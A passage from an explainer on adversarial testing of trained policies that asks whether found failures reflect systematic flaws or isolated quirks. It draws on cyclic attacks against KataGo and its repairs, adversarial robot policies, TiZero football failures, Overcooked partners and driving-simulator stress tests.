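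The gift attack shows the same gap. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions its adversary produced. Win rates alone would suggest that the failure was an accident of one network, because the adversary won no games against the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, even at four visits.

#### People can learn the cyclic attack

Pelrine studied the cyclic adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005. Other people had built this program from KataGo, and it was the strongest available on the KGS Go server at the time. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would win virtually every game against anyone. He later beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

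Other people have since used the idea. *Vision transformer*, another page on the researchers' website, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs that cyclic attacks can beat.

Pelrine's wins are better evidence of a systematic flaw than the adversary's much larger number of wins. The adversary might win through an exact arrangement of stones that means nothing to a person. Pelrine played different moves in every game, so he could not have been reproducing such an arrangement. He must have learned a general idea from the records, roughly "get the program to form a ring and then surround it", which he could apply to positions and programs that had played no part in the search. He is a very strong amateur, though, and a beginner who knew the trick would probably still lose.

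#### A program without convolutions

Golaxy and FineArt, whose code is not public, probably use convolutional networks, and all the other programs on that list do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small squares, here two points by two. In every layer, information can pass directly between any two squares without being relayed from neighbour to neighbour.

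The researchers estimate that their program is about as strong as the best human professionals at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. But it had the same weakness. The original cyclic adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and after further training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring.

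Tseng and colleagues also built a ring position on a small 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning. The program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average, but when they exchanged one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. Their result counts against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions, although he had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. It does not count against the other part, that large rings are too rare in self-play for a network to learn to judge them. A transformer could learn a similar shortcut from the same kind of games, or misjudge rings for a different reason. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only against an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does. They do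 not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

#### Different versions of KataGo

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Wang and colleagues' tests of the adversary against several checkpoints, the versions of KataGo that its developers saved during training and published. Early in its own training, the adversary learned to beat a small, early checkpoint, but its methods did not work well against later ones. The finished cyclic adversary did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against the small early one. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities.

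The adversary's early wins followed no consistent strategy that an expert could recognise, and mostly showed that the Go program's early checkpoint had trouble judging liberties in many kinds of position. These failures are the closest thing in the Go experiments to isolated quirks, though they may only reflect a network that was still bad at the game. Later training evidently removed many of them without anyone having to identify them first.

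The adversary then began capturing large groups that were usually not rings. This worked against KataGo without search but almost never when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The adversary later settled on capturing rings.

Later attacks failed against the early checkpoint, but the researchers doubt that it recognized the danger. It often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the group under attack. A stronger player would skip such moves because they gain nothing in a normal game.

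Tseng and colleagues tested checkpoints from the transformer's training against the original cyclic adversary, along with checkpoints from a convolutional network they had trained in the same way for comparison. For both networks, checkpoints that were stronger at ordinary Go tended to be more vulnerable to the adversary, even though it is a very weak player.

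## Does training on a found failure remove the flaw behind it?

KataGo's developers and Tseng et al. both tried to fix the cyclic weakness with adversarial training, which means further training a policy on failures found by a search. The results help distinguish flaws from quirks, because the two should respond differently to this training.

If one wrong rule causes the failures and training corrects it, the policy should also stop failing on variants that were left out of training. If the failures are separate quirks, training on one should fix only that one, and the next search should find failures unrelated to the earlier ones.

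Training can also patch parts of a broad flaw without replacing the rule behind it. The parking policy, for example, might learn an exception for slot 3 but still look for a neighbouring car everywhere else. The original failure disappears in all three cases, so the tester cannot tell them apart by rerunning it and has to attack the repaired policy with a new search. If the new failures fit the description of the old ones, the training has probably left the rule in place.

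### KataGo's training on rings

In the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures it. In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on this attack. Online Go players found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

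The repair worked well against the original adversary, which had won every game against the June 2022 network playing without search. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network, also without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the same adversary. The adversary's games would rarely have reproduced the hand-written positions exactly, so the network must have learned something more general than the answers to those particular positions.

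The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and the adversary began to win again. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks.

| KataGo network | Training on rings | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search | Adversary's compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits | 10% |
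| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits | 9% |

The shares in the last column include the compute used to train the earlier adversaries from which the later ones started. The extra training alone took much less. Against the May 2024 network, it took 293 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), or 0.7% of the compute used to train that network.

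Each new adversary used a different kind of ring. Against the May 2023 network, the ring moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. Against the December 2023 network, the adversary's stones inside the ring formed nearly the same shape in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's training had left fewer weaknesses, so the adversary had to rely on a narrow one. Against the May 2024 network, the ring was longer and larger.

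The May 2024 result is the most informative, because three months earlier KataGo's developer had added positions from two of the researchers' adversaries to its training data. The adversary that had won 65% of its games against the December network now won only 3%. The gift adversary, which gets KataGo to give away two stones, fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games at 512 visits. Yet the network lost most of its games to the adversary with the larger ring, so it had learned to handle rings like those in its examples but not all rings.

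Training may have fully removed the flaw behind the gift attack, since that flaw seems much narrower. This remains unknown because the researchers did not train a new adversary to look for other gifts.

The table also shows the adversaries' win rates rising from one repaired network to the next. Each network faced a different adversary, so the rise does not prove that KataGo became weaker against rings, but it also gives no sign that another year of examples made the program safer. The adversary with the larger ring won 35% of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against that network. The December network therefore already had the weakness to larger rings, and training the earlier adversary had not exposed it.

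### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Tseng and colleagues also tried repairing a network repeatedly, hoping to exhaust the possible attacks. They started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the network with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary against the repaired network. This method needed no hand-written positions and gave the network a far larger share of ring games than KataGo's developers had used.

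The network quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary was a very weak player. The network also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably because its training data still included games against all of them. The repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, while finding the new attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as many.

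The final network must have learned its defence from the games against the adversaries. Becoming better at Go can also help a network resist an attack, but this one had not become better at the game overall, since at 4,096 visits each it lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network from which it had started.

The researchers then attacked the final network with three adversaries. One came from the ninth round. They trained the other two separately, without access to the networks from the first eight rounds. They called one of these "atari", the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, and the other "stall", because it passes for its first few moves.

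| Adversary | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Share of the network's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | Adversary from the eighth round | not given | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Atari | Early copy of the original adversary, before it used rings | 81% | 4% | not given | Under 5% |
| Stall | Finished original adversary | 91% | 5% | not given | 9% |

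All three win by capturing a ring. The atari adversary leaves many of its own stones open to capture and lets the network build a ring whose parts connect across small gaps. These connections are normally strong, because if the opponent plays in one half of a gap, the owner can play in the other. Finally, the adversary threatens to cut one of these connections. The network fills the gap, which uses up the ring's last liberty, and the adversary captures the ring. The network could have saved it by capturing some of the exposed stones instead.

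### Why the attacks still used rings

Apart from the gift adversary, every adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against a repaired network relied on a ring. This is partly because most of them descended from an adversary that already used rings, and further training tends to refine a trick that works. The nine adversaries from the repeated rounds are therefore weak evidence that rings are KataGo's main weakness.

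The atari adversary is better evidence, since it started from a copy that had not yet learned to use rings. But that copy was not neutral either, because it went on to find the cyclic attack in the original training run, and the atari adversary kept some of its early behavior. The gift adversary, however, started from the same copy and found a different attack.

The training schedule also favours ring attacks, because an adversary faces an opponent that searches more only after it has won often enough against one that searches less. The gift attack mostly stops working once KataGo searches deeply, whereas several ring attacks still win many games at 65,536 visits.

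Neither explanation would matter if the repairs had given the network a correct rule for judging rings, because the adversaries would then have had to find a different weakness to exploit. Instead, the network learned to defend against one variant and then lost to the next, even though the variants look much alike to a person. They differ in details such as the size of the group inside the ring, and Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against their attacks virtually every time.

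We would expect this if training had patched a broad flaw. Separate quirks would also explain why each repair failed to stop the next attack, but not why the next attack so often used another ring.

### How many holes are left?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, says in Go Magic's edited podcast interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. He thinks there are a great many kinds of fight between surrounded groups. These fights differ in how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are, and whether three or four groups are involved. Even ten such features with three possible values each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 kinds of fight.

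Wu says that the network applies what it has learned about ordinary groups to rings, because self-play rarely produces them, and that this gives the wrong answer for some combinations of features. An adversary needs to find only one such combination.

Wu gives an example of a shortcut that fails when a group of stones forms a ring. An eye is "false" if the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it, which makes it useless for keeping the group alive. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can work as real ones, because the stones are also connected the other way around the ring.

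This shortcut would make a ring look weaker than it is, whereas KataGo loses to the cyclic attack because it overestimates the ring's safety. If the network makes both mistakes, it has more than one wrong rule about rings. Training on examples that correct one mistake could then leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

If Wu is right, the flaw is still systematic in an important sense. Anyone can predict that some large rings will fool the network, though not exactly which ones, and adversaries have confirmed this prediction several times.

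#### Are the holes getting harder to find?

If each repair closes some of the holes, new attacks should take more compute to find. The evidence for this is good when the network searches deeply. The atari and stall adversaries beat the final network easily at 512 visits but won only about one game in 20 at 4,096, where the original adversary had won 97% against the unrepaired network. In the first two of the nine rounds, the adversaries reached 1,024 visits after 238 and 439 GPU-days of training. In rounds five to eight, none got beyond 64 visits, although the researchers deliberately kept some of those runs short.

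The repaired program was also harder for people to beat. Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, had beaten an unrepaired KataGo at 100,000 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the researchers' website, reports that he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at only 512 visits, using the attack designed for that network.

However, a network can still be vulnerable even when attacks on it are hard to find. The ninth-round adversary beat every earlier network in the series even at 4,096 visits, including those that the adversaries of rounds five, six and eight had struggled against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those networks were probably no more robust than the final one, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor versions of the attack. When Pelrine switched to the larger ring, he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits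 on his third attempt.

Progress in training an adversary is also hard to extrapolate. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against deep search. The atari adversary's progress had stalled when the researchers stopped training it, but they could not rule out a similar jump. At low visit counts, the repairs seem to have added little to the compute needed for an attack. After 500 GPU-days, the atari adversary won more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the unrepaired network.

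The repairs therefore seem to have narrowed the flaw, but by an unknown amount. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover it, since defending against any one attack takes little effort, but the difficulty is the effort needed to find the attacks. Training on a wide range of situations instead of adding failures one at a time may help, as training on sharper turns did for the driving agents and minimax-regret training did for the maze agents.

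### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed since these tests. Work on blind spots and particular misjudgements in its main networks continued through 2025, according to a note in *Extra Networks*, KataGo's list of specially trained versions. In August 2026, the project began switching self-play to transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than its earlier models. This switch alone is unlikely to remove the weakness, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to ring attacks.

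There seem to be no published results for a new adversary trained against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. KataGo's own strength ratings are no substitute for such results, since they come from games between KataGo networks, which rarely produce the rings in question. The newest network the researchers attacked dates from May 2024, and they did not test a larger and stronger kind of network that KataGo released the same month.

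### A repaired quantum-error decoder

A much smaller experiment outside games shows a similar pattern. Quantum computers make frequent errors. A decoder is a program that uses repeated measurements to infer whether an error has corrupted the stored information. Ikeda (2025), in *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a neural-network decoder trained on data from Google's quantum hardware. Each input was only eight bits, from four detector locations in two rounds of measurement. The attacker, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, started from inputs for which the decoder correctly reported no error and flipped bits until it reported one.

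The attacker succeeded on 91.2% of the test examples and needed 1.02 bit flips on average. It nearly always flipped the same bit, from the final round of measurement. Ikeda then retrained the decoder on the altered examples. Successful attacks through that bit fell by 96%, and the old attacker's overall success rate fell to 16.2%. The decoder's accuracy on ordinary data dropped from about 96% to 94.5%.

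A new attacker, trained from scratch against the repaired decoder, found a different weak bit. Ikeda does not give the attacker's overall success rate, so it is unclear how much safer the decoder had become. Like the first weak bit, the new one came from the final round, and Ikeda suggests that the original decoder may have given that round too much weight. If so, the retraining corrected the decoder's response to one bit but not its bias toward the final round, much as KataGo learned only about particular rings.

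The evidence for a shared cause is thin, though. Three of the seven remaining bits came from the final round, so a weak bit would have come from that round 43% of the time by chance. Some of the successful attacks also may not have exposed a mistake. Ikeda treats "no error" as the right answer even after the flip, but a changed measurement can be a good reason for a decoder to change its answer.

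## Do failures found in other multi-agent games share a cause?

Nearly every successful attack on the repaired Go programs used a large ring of stones. Researchers have also searched for failures in games where simulated robots fight, football teams compete, and two cooks share a kitchen. The failures in these games look much more varied, so a common cause is harder to find.

### Robots that fall without contact

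Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked policies that control humanoid robots in two-player games. Other researchers had trained these victims by self-play, against old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps. The adversary controls only its own body, but the victim's inputs include the positions of its opponent's joints, so the adversary can change some of those inputs by changing its pose.

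In the game You Shall Not Pass, the victim is a runner trying to cross a finish line, and the adversary is a blocker trying to stop it. The adversary wins 86% of games without ever standing up or touching the runner. It falls to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over too.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner. They replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with fixed values from the start of a typical game and left everything else unchanged.

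| Runner | Normal blocker wins | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Masked | 78% | 1% or less |

The masked runner, which cannot see its opponent's position, beats the adversary 99% of the time. The original runner could therefore have avoided its defeats, which come from how it reacts to that position. But the result does not show which faulty rule, if any, the runner follows.

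### Is any unfamiliar opponent enough?

Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would make the runner fail, since in self-play it had mostly met opponents that behaved sensibly. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that applied no force to its joints. Both opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling. The same opponents won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shootout, but a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of those wins may have come from ordinary misses.

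The activity inside the victims' networks also counts against this explanation. The researchers recorded a victim's activity during games with a normal opponent and fitted a statistical model of which patterns were usual. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the randomly moving opponent's was only slightly less unusual. Since the adversary wins 86% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the random opponent wins almost none, unusual activity accompanies the failures but predicts them poorly.

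If the runner were weak against unfamiliar opponents in general, it would therefore lose far more often than it does. An opponent lying down is probably not enough to make it fall either, since a humanoid that applies no force presumably collapses. The runner seems vulnerable to some narrower set of movements, and nobody knows whether a simple rule describes them. A tester could look for one by feeding the runner altered versions of the adversary's recorded poses, such as mirrored or slowed-down ones, and noting which still make it fall.

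The sumo results suggest that the weakness also depends on the training run. An adversary in this game loses if it falls over, so it learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, which differed only in their random seed, the attack won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than the best normal opponents won.

The attack worked poorly when four-legged "ants" replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this because the ant's pose supplies only 15 of the victim's inputs, compared with 24 for the humanoid's. But an ant is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

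#### A new attack after retraining

Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further, with about half its games against the adversary and half against a normal blocker. The adversary's win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10%, while the normal blocker's rose by about nine percentage points, to 57%. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, won at least as often as the old one had, but it did so by lying in the runner's way and tripping it. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) takes the change of tactic as a sign that the retrained runner is more robust.

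In Go, by contrast, new attacks on the repaired programs mostly still used rings. The runner's extra training seems to have removed its tendency to fall without contact, or at least made it much harder to exploit. The new adversary also beat the original runner, so that runner must already have had both weaknesses. They probably have different causes, since only one depends on contact.

### A football team with many kinds of failure

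In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) present MADRID, a search designed to find many different failures of one policy. They applied it to TiZero, which controls a team's ten outfield players in simulated football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and beaten earlier methods by a wide margin.

A configuration is the starting position of the ball and all 20 outfield players. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 small areas where the ball might start, and its archive has one cell per area for each of 51 reference policies. These policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple bots built into the game. The archive can therefore hold up to 8,160 configurations.

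1. MADRID fills some of the cells with random configurations.
2. It picks a stored configuration and moves the players and the ball slightly at random.
3. It estimates TiZero's regret from the new configuration, by comparing TiZero with the reference policy.
4. It finds the cell for the ball's new position. If that cell is empty or holds a configuration with lower regret, the new configuration goes in.

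Nobody has the best possible football policy, which true regret requires, so Samvelyan and colleagues use the reference policy instead:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero).

V(A, B) is 1 if team A scores first, −1 if team B does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 time steps (a full game has 3,000). TiZero is the opponent in both matches, so the formula compares how well the reference policy and TiZero play as the other team. The estimate is 1 if the reference policy scores where TiZero does not, or if TiZero concedes a goal where the reference policy does not. The researchers average the result over four repetitions.

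On random configurations, TiZero played better than the reference policies, so the average regret was slightly below zero. Strange line-ups alone therefore don't make TiZero play worse than the reference policies, much as strange opponents alone did not defeat the runner. After the search, a weaker reference policy outperformed TiZero in about 90% of the stored configurations, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

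Luck probably inflates these figures, because the simulation is partly random and the search keeps the highest of many noisy estimates without rerunning any stored configuration. Suppose TiZero and the reference policy each score half the time from some configuration and never concede. There is a 1 in 256 chance that the reference policy scores in all four of its matches and TiZero in none, which gives a regret of 1. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) attributes most of the matches without a goal to the game's randomness.

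But luck is unlikely to explain all the failures. Altering stored configurations led to higher regret than drawing new random ones for the same archive, which suggests that similar configurations tend to cause similar failures.

#### Where on the pitch TiZero fails

MADRID found configurations with high regret in every part of the pitch. Regret tended to be highest when the ball started near the goal that the reference policy was attacking. TiZero attacks the same goal from the same positions in the comparison match, so the high regret there largely reflects TiZero missing chances that a weaker policy scores from.

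The way regret is measured contributes to this pattern. A team is much more likely to score within 128 steps if the ball starts near the goal, so a tactical mistake in midfield may not affect the regret estimate.

#### Which failures suggest a rule?

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-ranked configurations and described eleven kinds of failure. They did not sort the failures by cause, but five of the descriptions suggest a rule that a tester could check.

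| What TiZero does | Rule that might explain it |
|---|---|
| Fails to stop an attacker who moves slowly with the ball | Players always sprint |
| Shoots while sprinting and misses easy chances | Players always sprint |
| Passes to teammates who are clearly offside | Players ignore offside positions when passing |
| Keeps the ball when a teammate has a better chance | Players near the goal prefer shooting to passing |
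| Shoots from a narrow angle | Players shoot without first improving their position |
| Shoots into its own goal | None apparent |
| Runs back and forth with the ball | None apparent |
| Sends a defender along a poor path, which leaves the attacker free | None apparent |
| Runs the wrong way as a team and leaves one attacker alone | None apparent |
| Hesitates before shooting | None apparent |
| Runs away from a ball it could reach before the goalkeeper | None apparent |

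Sprinting is the most convincing explanation. It accounts for one failure in defence and another in attack, and TiZero's players sprint throughout every episode, including the ones they play well. A tester could make the players stop sprinting just before each shot and see whether they score more often. TiZero's handling of the offside rule is also easy to check, by moving a teammate from just onside to just offside and seeing whether TiZero still passes.

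The other failures are harder to predict. TiZero sometimes shoots too early, from a narrow angle, and sometimes too late, so a useful rule would have to specify when it makes each mistake. Hesitation was the most common failure when the reference policy was a built-in bot, but nobody has described which chances make TiZero hesitate. The own goals and the team's run in the wrong direction may have an unnoticed cause, or may depend on the exact line-up.

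Even the four proposed rules are explanations made after the failures were found. In Johnson and colleagues' study of image recognition, only about half of such descriptions correctly predicted new errors. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on these failures to future work, so there is no evidence from retraining either.

#### Diversity by design

An archive built for diversity will return diverse failures, even if they share a cause. If TiZero's only flaw were its constant sprinting, MADRID could still fill all 160 cells, each with the ball in a different place, and the flaw would look like many separate weaknesses. The usual search bias does the opposite and makes failures look more clustered than they are.

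The variety in the eleven descriptions is better evidence of several flaws, because the cells are not defined by type of mistake. But the design encourages this variety too. Some cells place the ball where only an attacking mistake is likely, others where only a defensive one is, and each reference policy reveals whatever it does better than TiZero. The paper also does not report how many configurations show each failure, so constant sprinting might explain most of the archive or very little.

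### Partners who do not sabotage the game

In a fully cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. An adversary trained to lower the victim's score can therefore succeed by refusing to work or by blocking the victim's path. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. When they trained ordinary adversaries in a coin-collecting game, every victim scored zero. No policy could succeed with a partner that sabotages the game, so these scores are not evidence of flaws in the victims.

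Their solution is to require the adversary to be rational, which means that its policy must be the best possible one for working with at least one partner:

minimise U(victim, adversary), where the adversary is a best response to some partner π′.

Suppose two people, a victim and an adversary, meet in a corridor. Each gets 1 point if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. The adversary can also block the corridor, in which case each loses a point. An ordinary adversary tries to minimize the victim's expected total reward, so it always blocks. A rational adversary never blocks, because blocking is not the best choice with any partner. But if the victim always keeps left, a rational adversary may keep right and collide with it, since keeping right would be best with someone who also keeps right. The victim can learn from this collision to choose a side at random, which would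 average half a point with any rational partner.

Lauffer and colleagues apply this requirement in training by adding a third policy, the manipulator. The adversary is trained to score well with the manipulator, so it gains nothing by sabotaging the game. The manipulator is trained to make the adversary and the victim do badly together. It calculates how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns next, and uses this to steer the adversary towards habits that work with the manipulator but fail with the victim. The adversary also plays some training games with the victim, so that it does not fail merely because the victim is unfamiliar. The researchers discard the manipulator after training. They have no proof that the resulting adversary is always rational.

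#### Two cooks in a small kitchen

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. In a cramped kitchen, a policy trained by self-play scored 240 points with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with the adversary. The self-play policy relied on the cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary had learned to move counterclockwise. Each cook waited for the other to get out of the way, so they made almost no progress.

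This failure is a good candidate for a systematic flaw, specifically a misgeneralised heuristic. Moving clockwise works with every partner who does the same, but it should fail with any partner who insists on going the other way. The failure was probably avoidable. When Lauffer and colleagues used their method to train two cooks whose strategies differed as much as possible, the two still scored 240 together.

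But the evidence comes from one victim and one kind of adversary. A stronger test would pair the victim with several independently designed partners, some moving clockwise and some counterclockwise, to measure whether their direction predicts the score.

### Is self-play the common cause?

The robots, TiZero, the cook and the Go programs all trained by self-play. In a competitive game, a policy trained this way learns to withstand opponents like itself, but it may never meet the unusual opponents that would expose its other weaknesses. Gleave adds that self-play relies on the assumption that players can be ranked, so a policy that beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. The runner's results violate this assumption, because masking makes the runner worse against a normal blocker but much better against the adversary.

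In a cooperative game, by contrast, both players lose reward when one exposes the other's weakness, so self-play teaches them to avoid situations where that weakness matters. For example, two cooks who always move clockwise have no reason to practise moving any other way.

Self-play could therefore explain why all these policies have gaps in their training, but not why each learned its particular wrong rule. Someone who knew only that TiZero had trained by self-play could not have predicted that its players would always sprint. In cooperative games, though, self-play does support a broader prediction, that such policies will do badly with partners who trained differently. In the cramped kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues found that separately trained self-play cooks often worked well together but often scored close to zero with cooks trained by other methods.

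The coin-collecting game allows comparison with other kinds of training. Lauffer and colleagues used two rational adversaries in this game. One minimises the victim's score, and the other searches for regret by looking for partners with whom another agent does well but the victim does not. The scores are average rewards.

| How the victim trained | Score at the end of training | With the score-minimising adversary | With the regret-seeking adversary |
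|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational, regret-seeking adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| With a partner trained to play differently | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

A tester who used only the score-minimising adversary would have found almost nothing wrong with the self-play policy. The regret-seeking adversary exposed a severe weakness, and training against an adversary of that kind prevented most of it, which suggests that the choice of training partners matters a great deal. But the policy in the last row trained with a deliberately different partner and was still nearly as weak as the self-play policy, so self-play cannot be the only cause.

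## Are failures in simulated driving flaws of the driver or of the test?

A crash in a driving simulator may come from a mistake by the driver, from traffic that no driver could have escaped, or from the simulator itself, which only approximates real roads. Computer Go has no such gap between the test and the real task, because the program plays the actual game.

### The most probable crash

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The search controls how the episode starts, and at every time step it sets each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed.

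A probability model defines which disturbances are ordinary. On average, pedestrians keep walking at a constant speed and the sensors are accurate. Let Mₜ be the size of the disturbance at step t relative to its usual variation (its Mahalanobis distance from the average). If the sequence ends in a collision, the search receives

score = −Σ log(1 + Mₜ), summed over the time steps.

A run that ends without a collision also loses at least 10,000 points, and more the farther the pedestrian ends up from the car. A policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances that maximise this score. A score near zero means almost nothing unusual had to happen for the car to crash.

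Koren and colleagues used a formula as the driver in these tests, rather than a learned policy. The formula, called the Intelligent Driver Model, follows the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. They modified it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead and to ignore anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

| Pedestrians | Best score | What the search made them do | Whom the researchers blame |
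|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the middle of the lane | −62 | Turn towards the car | Pedestrian |
| One, starting 4 m from the middle of the lane | −1.7 | Keep walking almost normally | Car |
| Two, starting on opposite sides | −52 | One turns towards the car | Pedestrian |

The second crash reveals a systematic flaw. The car reacts only once the pedestrian enters the road, so anyone who knows this rule can predict that the car will hit other people who step out quickly. But Koren and colleagues had written the rule and knew it was unsafe. If the driver had been a neural network, a tester would have seen the crash but could not have read the rule behind it.

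The other two crashes give the car's designer no useful information, as the researchers acknowledge. The search returned them because it counted any collision as a success.

### Crashes the car could not avoid

AIProbe checks whether a failure was avoidable by having a planner search for a way to avoid it. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses traffic rules instead. The rules come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the minimum safe distance between road users and for how each must respond when they get too close. The modified search rewards a crash only if the car responded improperly for more than a chosen share of the episode.

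The researchers drew 1,000 sequences each from the original and modified searches. In the most common type of crash from the original search, the car was not at fault. In every crash from the modified search, the car had responded improperly at some point, in most cases for more than a quarter of the episode.

However, these rules assign responsibility rather than identify the cause. In one example, a pedestrian walks out in front of the car, which doesn't stop. Corso and colleagues say the car is clearly to blame, but they attribute the failure to sensor noise, which the search had added. A good driving policy might also fail if it received the same false measurements. The rules also apply only once a collision is imminent, so they may miss an earlier mistake, such as approaching the crossing too fast.

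In a second experiment, with two cars and two pedestrians, the original search returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. Corso and colleagues then added a reward for failures whose paths differed from those of earlier failures. With the same number of iterations, the search returned 15 failures caused by pedestrians, 4 in which the first car braked too little, and 6 in which the second car followed the first too closely.

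The consistent pattern in the first 25 failures therefore came from the search and the scoring. The car's own mistakes appeared only after the researchers changed the search's reward.

### Does the same test fail twice?

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nobody has changed anything. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA, a widely used simulator, were potentially flaky. They attributed this to unintended randomness in the simulator, for example from bugs and the software that draws the images.

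Fixing the random seed does not necessarily eliminate variation between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and processes running at the same time as sources of variation in supposedly deterministic simulators. The system under test can also make random choices.

Even a little flakiness can cause most of the failures found in a search for rare ones. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 scenarios once each. The driver always fails in 10 of them, and in a third of the scenarios it fails 5% of the time by chance. The tester will see about 27 failures, and about 17 of them will be chance events that look like isolated quirks. Rerunning each failure four times and keeping only those that recur every time would remove nearly all of the chance events, since each has only a 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, chance of recurring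 in all four reruns.

A failure that recurs 5% of the time can still matter. If the variation between runs resembles something on real roads, such as small differences in timing, the driver is unreliable in that scenario. If the variation comes from a simulator bug, the failure may never occur on real roads.

### Does it fail in another simulator?

A failure can recur every time in one simulator and never in another. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used three simulators (Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG) to test three neural-network drivers that had learned lane-keeping from human driving data. On one 70-metre road with three bends, a driver left its lane in Donkey and BeamNG but not in Udacity.

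The researchers call a failure valid if it also occurs in a different simulator. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid. An earlier method, which runs separate searches in two simulators and merges the results, reached 65%. The researchers' own method runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search and favours roads on which both give similarly bad results. It reached 70%.

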